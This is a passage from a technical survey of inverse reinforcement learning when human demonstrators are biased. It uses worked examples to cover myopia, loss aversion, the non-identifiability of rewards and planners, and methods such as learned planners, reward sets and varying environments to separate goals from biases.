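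In 2015, Henry Farber examined every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013 and found the opposite pattern. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have anticipated the good day. Only a few behaved as though they had a fixed target, and drivers who stayed in the job learned to respond more strongly to good days. Farber's much larger dataset is strong evidence against assuming that a typical driver has a daily target. A learner that assumed such a target would risk treating an ordinary reason for going home, such as tiredness, as a bias.

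### Caution near irreversible failure

Even when someone does seem to weigh losses more than gains, she may be pursuing her goals in the best way. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, June 2026) proves part of this claim and supports the rest with calculations in 495 settings. The planner in the paper has no loss aversion and uses the correct probabilities, but it fails permanently if its wealth falls to zero, as a person might through bankruptcy.

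In one setting, a safe action always adds 1 to the planner's wealth. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. A planner that considered only the next step would always take the risk. The optimal planner plays safe in the 30 states nearest to failure, where one loss would cause failure, and otherwise takes the risk.

In another setting, wealth tends to fall whatever the planner does. The safe action reduces it by 16. The risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The optimal planner takes the risk in the 16 states nearest to failure, because the safe action would cause certain failure at the next step and a win would at least postpone it. The same planner is therefore cautious when wealth tends to rise and takes risks when it tends to fall, much as prospect theory describes people.

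Chen's theorem concerns the ratio between the future value that the planner loses through a bad result and the future value it gains through a good one. When both actions improve its position on average and a bad result is at least as large as a good one, this ratio settles above 1 as wealth grows. If the win and the loss are the same size, the limit is $1/z$, where $z$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

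$$\gamma\Big(p\,z + \frac{1-p}{z}\Big) = 1$$

and $p$ is the chance of winning. With $\gamma$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.65, the limit is 2.14, close to the usual estimate of $\lambda$. The resemblance is partly superficial, because the ratio leaves out the immediate reward. Far from failure, both differences in future value shrink towards zero, so the planner takes the risk even though the ratio stays at 2.14. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of psychological loss aversion and does not claim that it explains human behaviour.

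The result still matters for IRL, because a learner that fits loss aversion to single choices would infer the wrong preferences for this planner. The learner would need a $\lambda$ above 1.39 to explain why the planner plays safe in the first setting, and a $\lambda$ below 0.86 to explain why it gambles in the second. The planner actually weighs gains and losses equally, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

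In the first setting, a helper that "corrected" the supposed loss aversion would take the risky action near failure, with a 35% chance of permanent ruin each time. If loss aversion is added to a learner that already includes the failure state, the learner attributes part of the person's caution to loss aversion and underestimates how much she minds failure.

A person's choices when a loss would not ruin her can help to distinguish loss aversion from caution about ruin. Someone who is loss averse may refuse a favourable bet even when she has plenty of savings. Someone who refuses it with a month's savings but accepts it with a year's may be protecting herself from ruin, and a helper should not correct her.

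## When the kind of bias is unknown

A learner can allow for myopia, false beliefs or loss aversion only if someone has told it which of them to look for. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot work out both the bias and the reward from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

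### Four explanations of the same breakfasts

Suppose the hungry walker chooses without noise, so she always stops at the stall when she starts from home and always goes to the café when she starts from her sister's flat. The true explanation is that the café is worth 3 to her, the roll is worth 1, and she discounts by 0.5 per street. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs of reward and planner that fit any behaviour perfectly.

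| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Best order from home | Best order from her sister's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (true) | Café 3, roll 1 | Discounts too steeply | Café | Café |
| Rational | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest reward | Roll | Café |
| Perverse | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest reward | Café | Roll |
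| No goals | Nothing | Acts this way whatever the reward | Either | Either |

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, observing behaviour cannot rule out any reward. As a result, whatever a helper does, there is a reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could lose.

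More data would not change this, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person does in every state. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies her reward up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the learner knows how she plans.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

The perverse walker seems absurd, and we might hope to exclude her by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument has three steps:

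1. Take the shortest program for the true pair.
2. Add a line that applies the planner to the reward. The program now produces her complete behaviour.
3. Add another line or two that define a reward of 1 for doing exactly that. The program now describes the rational walker.

The rational explanation and the other two are therefore never much longer than the true one. Reversing the true pair by putting a minus sign in front of both her reward and her planner adds just as little length. Her behaviour stays the same, but a helper would now think that she likes the café less than the roll.

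The true pair is probably longer than these alternatives, because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is longer but do not prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but they would have to find the pair first.

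People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions not learned from behaviour. One might be that people usually do fairly well at getting what they want. The theorem does not establish how few such assumptions a learner needs, and each available method chooses different ones.

| Method | What it assumes |
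|---|---|
| One named bias | The form of the bias |
| A mixture of biases | Something close to the true bias is on the list |
| A planner learned from known rewards | People plan in the same way in every task, and we know what they want in some |
| A planner learned without known rewards | People plan in the same way in every task, and nearly optimally |
| A set of compatible rewards | A limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour |
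| Inferring beliefs | We know what the person wants, and she is good at getting it |

An assumption can single out one explanation of a person's choices and still select the wrong one. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer a demonstrator's reward and beliefs together, using a prior that favours accurate beliefs. At the wet rocks, the walker's choices fit a 5% believed chance of falling with a fall worth −20, or a 30% chance with a fall worth +5. Both explain her choices equally well, so even a weak prior selects the second, because 30% is the real chance. The prior suits the skilled simulated robots on which Wei and colleagues tested their method, but it selects the wrong pair for a walker who underestimates the chance of falling.

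### Learning the planner with a neural network

A researcher could let a neural network learn how people plan instead of specifying a bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a value iteration network, whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates with adjustable weights. The network takes a map and a reward and returns behaviour. It is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the reward or the weights would change the behaviour.

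The first algorithm uses tasks with known rewards to train the network, adjusting its weights until it turns each reward into the demonstrator's behaviour. The algorithm then freezes the weights and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour on that task.

The second algorithm works without known rewards and assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator's behavior. Only the initial training keeps the network's planning near optimal.

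The test used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The simulated demonstrators had one of five biases: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence that moves would go as intended, or underconfidence. Each bias was simulated with and without noise, and an optimal and a noisy-rational demonstrator brought the total to twelve. The learner received 8,000 complete policies, and the first algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score was the true reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

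| Planner the learner used | Five biases without noise | Five biases with noise | All twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86% | 55% | 67% |
| Network trained to be noisy-rational | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for an optimal planner | 95% | 56% | 72% |

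On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. But most of this advantage came from the noisy demonstrators. Without noise, learning the bias was no better than assuming there was none.

The last row shows an exact model, which uses ordinary calculation instead of a network. When the demonstrator was optimal, it recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned planners. It also did better than them on every noiseless bias, although it ignored the bias completely. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the gain from adapting to the bias, and that the idea needs better differentiable planners. The exact model also ignored noise, however, and scored only 8.7% with a noisy-rational demonstrator.

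The task may have made biases look less harmful than they are. A demonstrator who eventually reached the best square revealed where it was, and a helper that used this information could perform nearly perfectly. When the hungry walker starts from home, she never reaches the café, so her behaviour gives no such clue.

A check by Shah and colleagues illustrates the theorem. When they removed the near-optimal start from the second algorithm, its score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. It had found a planner and reward that together matched the behaviour, but the reward was useless by itself.

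### Learning the reward without a planner

The clearest improvement on this benchmark since 2019 came from removing the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Will Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. With 5,000 training examples, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and always matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first algorithm. The comparison used the original 2019 planner, so it does not show how well a newer differentiable planner would do.

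The method can also infer a goal from behaviour that does not look like an attempt to reach it. In one test, a simulated robot arm drew a circle around the mirror image of its target. On a scale where 0 means no closer than the start and 1 means at the target, a robot trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.93, and one trained on the true reward averaged 0.96. Robots trained with three standard methods that copied the demonstrations ended up further from the target than they started.

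That result took 1,280 training tasks, with 10,000 states labelled with their reward in each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states, the score fell to 0.50. The behaviour the network is later used to interpret must also come from the same source as the behaviour it was trained on. A researcher could pay the walker to act as though the café were worth 3, but the walker would not be hungry in the same way. The network would learn how she behaves when paid.

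The theorem still applies to this method. The woman who hates crowds makes the same choices as the hungry walker, so a network trained on both kinds of people would give the same answer for both, an average weighted by how common each kind was in the training data. The labels supply information that behaviour lacks, but only for people like those in the training set.

### When an approximate bias is good enough

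If learning the planner takes so much data, a roughly correct guess about the bias may be more practical. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner also did better when it got the form of the bias slightly wrong, assuming a low discount factor for a demonstrator with a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

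The breakfast example shows why. The table gives the café reward a learner would infer under different assumptions, with $\beta$ = 2 and the true reward still 3.

| What the learner assumes | Inferred from mornings at home | Inferred from her sister's |
|---|---|---|
| No myopia (discount factor 0.95) | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Discount factor 0.7 | 1.09 | 2.14 |
| Discount factor 0.6 | 1.74 | 2.50 |
| Discount factor 0.5 (true) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
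| Discount factor 0.4 | 5.86 | 3.75 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, $k$ = 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

A helper should order from the café for her when she is at home if the café's reward is above 1.17. A learner that assumes a value of 0.6 or 0.4, or hyperbolic discounting, is wrong about her but still leads the helper to order the right breakfast. Assuming a value of 0.7 improves the estimate, but not enough to change what the helper orders.

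Overcorrecting for bias is also risky. If the café were worth 1 to her, a learner that assumed 0.4 would infer a value of 1.95 from her mornings at home, and the helper would order a breakfast she did not want. A noisy-rational learner that fitted $\beta$ would also have been a stronger baseline in Chan and colleagues' tests.

Their results apply when the learner assumes approximately the right bias. Assuming a different kind of bias can mislead it badly. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

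A learner can reduce this danger by considering several biases at once, as Evans and colleagues' learner did with naive, sophisticated and consistent planners. It then assigns a probability to each explanation, which a helper can use to decide what to do. Suppose the helper is deciding whether to persuade a woman at home to walk to the café. If she is myopic, the café is worth 2.57 as she sees it in the evening, and if she hates crowds it is worth 0.375. The roll is worth 1 either way. Persuading her is the better choice on average if the probability of myopia is above 28%.

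But both explanations predict the same choices on ordinary mornings, so observing those choices does not change this probability from the analyst's initial value. The mixture makes the remaining uncertainty explicit but does not resolve it, and it cannot include a bias that nobody has thought of.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach is to give up on finding a single reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how people choose. Someone states a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward $r$ that respects all the limits:

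$$\max_{\pi}\, J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$. The conditions are linear in the reward, so a computer can handle them efficiently in small problems. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set if the stated limits are correct.

For example, the hungry walker at home goes to the café on 22% of mornings. By her evening view, she falls short by 1.22 on average. If the analyst states a limit of 1.25 on this shortfall, the set contains every café reward from 0 to 3.04, including the true value but also values for which the roll is better. If the analyst is too optimistic about her and states a limit of 0.1, the set runs from 0.64 to 1.32 and excludes the true value.

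The method works best when several people make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested it on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a version of the noise model, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. The noise model gives high rewards to common behaviour, and nearly everyone went the wrong way at any given shortcut.

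They found the same pattern when training a small language model on arithmetic with five tools, using demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. The set-based method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, and the noise model did so 32% of the time, worse than chance.

Twenty people who share a bias would help much less. If all of them were as hungry as the walker, the last nineteen would add no new constraints. The set also always contains useless rewards, such as one that values everything equally. To choose a single reward, Kim and colleagues take the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor, which adds another assumption about what the demonstrators want. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, but behaviour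 alone cannot show when the limits have become too tight.

### How far behaviour reveals beliefs

Several recent results, mostly about AI agents, show how precisely an observer can infer beliefs from behaviour when the goals are known, as they were for the monkeys and the tennis players. In a simple case from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments and scores a point for a cure. The agent switches treatments at the odds where it considers them equally good, so those odds constrain its beliefs about how well each one works.

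*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to agents that can pursue long sequences of goals. Its algorithm offers the agent many choices between two incompatible goals, and each choice shows which goal the agent is better placed to achieve. For instance, we could ask the walker to bet on how many times she would fall in 20 crossings of the rocks. If she believes that the chance of falling on each crossing is 5%, she prefers "more than zero" to "zero", but "at most one" to "more than one". Someone who knew that the real chance was 30% would switch from "more than" to "at most" at about six falls.

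They prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ limits how far its chance of success falls below the best possible, as a proportion. With $P$ = 0.3, $n$ = 101 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. If the agent is skilled only at goals that it must reach in a single step, its behaviour gives no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, with a less accurate estimate.

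In this formula $P$ is the real probability, and the agent's beliefs are correct because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. The walker's bets would reveal her false belief, but she would lose many of them, so the guarantee does not cover her. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent lacks this competence, there is a false model of the world under which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who recovers that model has found a rationalisation of the behaviour, and needs an outside check to know whether that rationalisation is accurate.

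Even accurate beliefs about familiar situations may not determine what an agent will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. It must now treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Its past behaviour is consistent with believing that either treatment is better for them. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

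Bellot and colleagues then loosen their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients may be slightly wrong, the range in their example widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. Behaviour no longer limits the range if the AI's actual goal might have nothing to do with the one we observe, or if the AI knows that something has changed but we don't know how. These results therefore help most when an agent is competent and we already know its goals, whereas IRL has to infer the goals of people whose competence is in doubt.

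### Choosing a method

The choice should depend on what the analyst knows apart from the behaviour, since the theorem shows that the behaviour cannot settle it.

If independent evidence points to one bias, the analyst should model that bias and treat its strength as uncertain. Such evidence could be, for example, a preference between two payments that reverses when both are delayed by a month, or the person's stated belief about the odds. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that an approximate model of the bias is usually worth having.

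If several biases are plausible, using a mixture of them is safer than picking the one that fits best, because a small difference in fit is weak evidence about which reward is right. The analyst should check whether the candidate biases lead to different recommended actions. If they do, the prior may determine which action is chosen.

Learning a planner, or a direct map from behaviour to reward, makes sense when the analyst has many tasks with known rewards, performed by similar people in similar conditions. Shah and colleagues used thousands of such tasks on simple grids. On present evidence, the direct map is the better to try first.

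If nobody can name the bias but someone can defend a limit on how badly people choose, it makes sense to infer a set of rewards, preferably from demonstrators who make different mistakes. A helper can then act when every plausible reward in the set recommends the same action. For the walker at home, some rewards in the set from 0 to 3.04 favor one breakfast and some favor the other, so the helper should ask her which to order.

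## Gathering data that separates goals from biases, and checking the result

When the rewards that fit a person's behaviour lead to different actions, the learner needs to observe the person in situations where those rewards predict different behaviour. More observations of the same kind will not show which reward is right. This is true even if the person has no bias.

### A painful fall or an unpleasant path

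Suppose another woman comes to the wet rocks on a day when the chance of falling is 5%, and she knows it. The viewpoint is worth 10 to her, the safe path 8 and a fall −20. The shortcut is therefore worth 8.5, and with $\beta$ = 2 she takes it 73% of the time. The learner knows all this except $F$, the reward for a fall, and $c$, the reward for walking on the rocks at all. Her choices show only that

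$$c + 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05\,F = 8.5$$

The true values, $c$ = 0 and $F$ = −20, satisfy this equation. So do $c$ = −1 and $F$ = 0, which describe someone who doesn't mind falling but dislikes the rocks.

This is an example of reward shaping. For any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as $r$. In the example, with no discounting, $h$ is −20 for the fall and zero elsewhere. It removes the penalty from the fall and charges 5% of it to everyone who steps on the rocks.

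The two rewards stop being equivalent when the odds change. If the chance of falling rises to 10%, the true reward makes the shortcut worth 7, and she takes it 12% of the time. The shaped reward makes it worth 8 and predicts that she takes it 50% of the time.

Behaviour generally provides too few numbers to determine the reward. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, it provides one free probability per state, or ten numbers, but there are twenty rewards to infer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the ten missing numbers are the values of the states. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward reproduces the behaviour. If the learner treats every state as equally valuable, for instance, it explains each choice entirely by the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly do this, which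 amounts to assuming a myopic demonstrator.

They take the discount factor and the transition probabilities as given. Rawat and Rust count those as unknowns too, which makes

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

unknowns against $|S|(|A|-1)$ choice probabilities, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For ten states and two actions, that is 211 against 10.

### A second crossing

Observing the woman on the day when the chance of falling is 10% gives the learner a second equation, $c + 9 + 0.1F = 7$. The two equations have only one solution, $c = 0$ and $F = -20$.

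Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if someone pursues the same reward in two environments whose transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits her behaviour in both, that is evidence that the learner's model of her is wrong. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments do not differ enough, and the method fails, if some non-trivial shaping of the reward is consistent with the behaviour in both.

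Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a form of this condition that a computer can check in advance. The analyst stacks the transition probabilities of both environments into a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With ten states, there are 20 unknown state values, ten for each environment, and the rank must be 19 because the constant always remains free.

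Passing this test may not be enough in practice. If the two days at the rocks had risks of 5% and 6%, the equations would be almost the same. An error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between the two shortcut values would then shift $F$ by 10, compared with 2 for risks of 5% and 10%.

Some parts of a reward never affect behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of a person's actions, observing her in any number of environments won't identify her reward. For example, if her route has no effect on the weather, it won't reveal whether she loves or hates sunshine. A helper usually doesn't need to know, since it can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which every reward that fits her behaviour in two environments leads to the best plan in a third, so a helper may not need the exact reward.

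All these results assume that the learner has a correct model of how the person plans. The original walker believes the risk is 5% whatever it really is, so she takes the shortcut 73% of the time on both days. A learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate finds a unique solution, $c$ = −1.5 and $F$ = +10, which would mean that she finds the rocks slightly unpleasant and is as happy to fall as to reach the viewpoint. This reward fits her behaviour at every level of risk, so watching her on more days would only increase the learner's confidence in it.

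### Varying one thing at a time

Since behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from an unknown planner, the learner needs comparisons that change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| What changes | What the comparison can separate |
|---|---|
| The odds, when she knows them | How much she minds an outcome from how much she minds the act that risks it |
| The delay | Impatience from lack of interest |
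| The wording, with the same final amounts | Loss aversion from a dislike of gambling |
| The goal, when the researcher sets it | False beliefs or poor planning from unusual goals |
| The surroundings, such as how crowded the streets are | A bias from a preference that the record left out |

Varying the delay solves the breakfast problem. Suppose the learner knows that the roll is worth 1 and that $\beta$ is 2, but not the hungry walker's discount factor. She goes to the café on 22% of mornings from home and 73% from her sister's flat, so the learner can work out what the café is worth to her from each place:

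$$\gamma^3 R = 0.375, \qquad \gamma R = 1.5$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $\gamma^2$ = 0.25, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 3, both correct. The earlier learner had the same data but had fixed $\gamma$ at 0.95. After 100 mornings of each kind, it estimated $R$ as 1.08, give or take 0.15. The new learner would estimate 3, give or take about 1.2. It is less certain because it has to estimate her impatience too, but more data now brings its estimate closer to the true value.

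This calculation depends on knowing what the roll is worth. Econometricians call an option of known value an anchor action. Rawat and Rust explain that an analyst who knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the reward of one action in every state can work out all the other rewards from the choice probabilities. They describe a study of serialised fiction in which the anchor action is to stop reading. The researchers assume that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on.

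A wrong anchor does not worsen the fit, so the analyst may not notice it. Suppose a woman at the rocks has $c$ = −0.5 and $F$ = −10, but the learner assumes that $c$ is zero. When the risk is 5%, the learner infers that a fall is worth −20 to her and predicts her choices perfectly. When the risk is 10%, it predicts that she will take the shortcut 12% of the time, but she takes it 27% of the time.

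Besides the single choices described earlier, Cheng and colleagues study long-running decisions in which the learner designs the transition probabilities to infer the person's costs, risk measure and discount factor together. The learner gives a candidate explanation less weight the worse the person's choices would be if it were true, so a single careless answer need not rule out the right explanation.

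### When the learner has to intervene

A learner that sees only people's choices, and not the results, may be unable to separate a bias from the environment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from whether each one works. If a user overlooks half of her successes, an option that works 80% of the time seems to her to work 40% of the time, and she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 40% of the time. Classifiers trained on 20,000 simulated records of such users did no better than guessing.

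Interventions can expose some biases. A user with confirmation bias tends to perceive a failure as a success if she already trusts the option. When an observer makes that option fail repeatedly, unbiased users abandon it, but biased users keep choosing it. In the simulations, a user's next choice after 16 forced failures classified her correctly about 95% of the time. The test does not work for users who overlook successes, because they perceive forced failures just as unbiased users do.

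Biechy and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for real users, who would probably give up long before the sixteenth failure. They would prohibit fabricated results and test people only with their consent and when little is at stake. The result is mainly useful as a warning that an intervention has to suit the suspected bias.

### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose informative environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for this. The learner has a fixed set of environments and can ask an expert to demonstrate in any of them. It first goes through the set in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest information gain:

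$$g(P) = \big\|\,H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2}\,\big\|$$

Here $H_P$ measures how much behaviour in environment $P$ would respond to small changes in each part of the reward, and $H_k$ is the sum of this measure over the $k$ demonstrations so far. The gain is large when $P$ would reveal something the earlier demonstrations did not.

At the rocks, suppose the learner has already seen many choices at a 5% risk and can next choose a day with a risk of 6%, 10% or 30%. It would learn little from the 6% day, which is so close to what it has already seen. It would learn almost nothing from the 30% day, because she would almost never take the shortcut even if her reward were slightly different. The 10% day is about eleven times as informative as the 6% day and thousands of times as informative as the 30% day. The learner needs a rough idea of her reward to make this comparison, so the method starts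 with a warm-up.

The researchers prove that, after the warm-up, the loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. Other environments can still have errors that no demonstration in the available ones would correct.

In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The benefit was greatest when the environments differed in uneven ways, and it vanished when they all revealed the same information. In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active choice also transferred better to new environments than the earlier method in *Environment Design for Inverse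 Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The learner often chose mazes that the expert could not solve. The simulated expert moves at random when it can't reach any goal, which shows that the remaining squares are equally valuable to it. A real person would more likely search for a way out, get annoyed or stop trying, and a learner that expected random movement would misread all of these. The guarantees assume an expert who follows the soft model with a known $\beta$. If the person may be biased, the analyst should instead look for environments in which the plausible combinations of reward and bias predict different behaviour.

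### How a bias can reveal more

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfect planner, as long as the learner knows the bias. Suppose the café is worth either 1.5 or 3, with equal probability, and the walker starts one street away and chooses without noise. If she discounts by 0.95, she goes to the café in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which value is correct. If she is hungry and discounts by 0.5, the café is worth 0.75 or 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for the roll. She then stops at the stall in the first case and goes to the café in the second, so the learner can infer the café's value from a single morning.

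Chan and colleagues describe this using mutual information, which measures how much a person's policy $\pi$ reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward $\theta$:

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the learner's uncertainty before it sees any behaviour, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is its average uncertainty afterwards. In the example, $H(\theta)$ is log 2, or 0.69. The patient walker's policy does not reduce it, while the hungry walker's reduces it by the full 0.69. Chan and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as the learner's initial uncertainty allows. Their first proof uses an artificial demonstrator who in effect encodes her reward in her actions, but they also prove it for a noisy-rational one. When one action is best under every candidate reward, a perfect planner always takes it, but a noisy-rational person takes it more often the higher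 its reward, so her choice frequencies reveal which reward she has.

Chan and colleagues' simulations are more informative about ordinary biases. The simulations used the same 20 random MDPs as before, but this time the learner knew the type and strength of each bias. With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfect planner, and the advantage grew with longer records. Noisy rationality at $\beta$ = 10 was the third most informative, after strong optimism and the belief that actions have little effect. The researchers picked the best strength for each bias from the results, so the comparison shows only that a bias can help.

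Prospect bias may be an exception because of how it was modelled. The demonstrator replaces each reward with a loss-averse, logarithmic version and then plans perfectly. This shrinks the differences between large rewards without making the demonstrator's plans reveal any more about them.

In the motorway merge, the learner had to choose between four rewards. If it ignored the behaviour, its log loss would be log 4, or 1.386.

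| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four rewards and so revealed almost nothing about the reward. The other two drivers sometimes overtook instead, and their log losses match what we would expect if an observer learned only which manoeuvre the driver chose. If two rewards lead to each manoeuvre, the observer is left with two candidates and an average log loss of 0.693. If three rewards lead to one manoeuvre and the fourth to the other, the average is 0.824.

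A second algorithm, which estimates the reward weights directly, also did better with short-sighted drivers. The cosine similarity between its estimates and the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three horizons. But the researchers started its search at the true weights, which would not be possible in a real application.

In all of these tests, the learner had an exact model of how far ahead the driver looked. A learner that modelled the same short-sighted driver as noisily rational drew badly wrong inferences. A learner therefore needs a good model of the bias to use the extra information in biased behaviour.

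### Asking people to be short-sighted

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more about their goals. They did not test this on people, and there are reasons to doubt it would work well.

The main difficulty is that people would have to follow the instruction precisely. If the walker tries to discount by 0.5 per street but actually discounts by 0.6, a learner that assumes 0.5 will infer from three streets away that the café's reward is 5.2 instead of 3. An instruction to look only a fixed number of steps ahead might be easier to follow, but a skilled driver may find it hard to ignore what she can see further ahead. Researchers could measure how well people comply by first giving them tasks with known rewards. Demonstrations in which drivers leave the road would have to take place in a simulator.

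A researcher who can change the environment may not need the instruction. From one street away, the patient walker's choice revealed nothing about the café's value because she preferred the café whether it was worth 1.5 or 3. From ten streets away, those values are discounted to 0.90 and 1.80, so she stops at the stall in the first case and goes to the café in the second. This gives the learner the same information without asking her to behave unnaturally. Deliberate myopia makes most sense when the researcher cannot vary the task but can train the demonstrator.

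### Checking an inferred reward

The most direct way to check a learned reward is to use it to predict what the person will do in a new environment. That environment has to change something that the suspected bias affects. The reward that made a fall worth +10 predicts the mistaken walker's choices at every level of risk, so observing more crossings would not reveal the error. But it also implies that she values stepping into the stream as much as reaching the viewpoint, so offering her a choice between the two, with both outcomes certain, would immediately refute it.

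Researchers can also test the whole method on tasks where they set the reward themselves, as Hong and colleagues did when they chose where to put the lander's pad. If the method fails to recover a known reward, they have no reason to trust it when the reward is unknown. Success is weaker evidence, because people may not show the same biases when pursuing an assigned goal as they do when pursuing their own.

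Another check is to ask the walker whether she agrees with what the reward implies. A café reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.95 mean that a café 21 streets away is better than the roll. If she rejects this in the evening, when she isn't hungry, either the café reward is too high or the discount factor doesn't match her considered view.

The analyst should also repeat the inference with different assumptions about the bias and the noise. The table shows this for the near and far mornings, with different assumed values of $\beta$ and the roll kept at 1. The last two columns use the patient discount factor of 0.95.

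| Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred discount factor | Inferred café reward | Best order from home | Furthest café worth the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 5.27 | Café | 32 streets |
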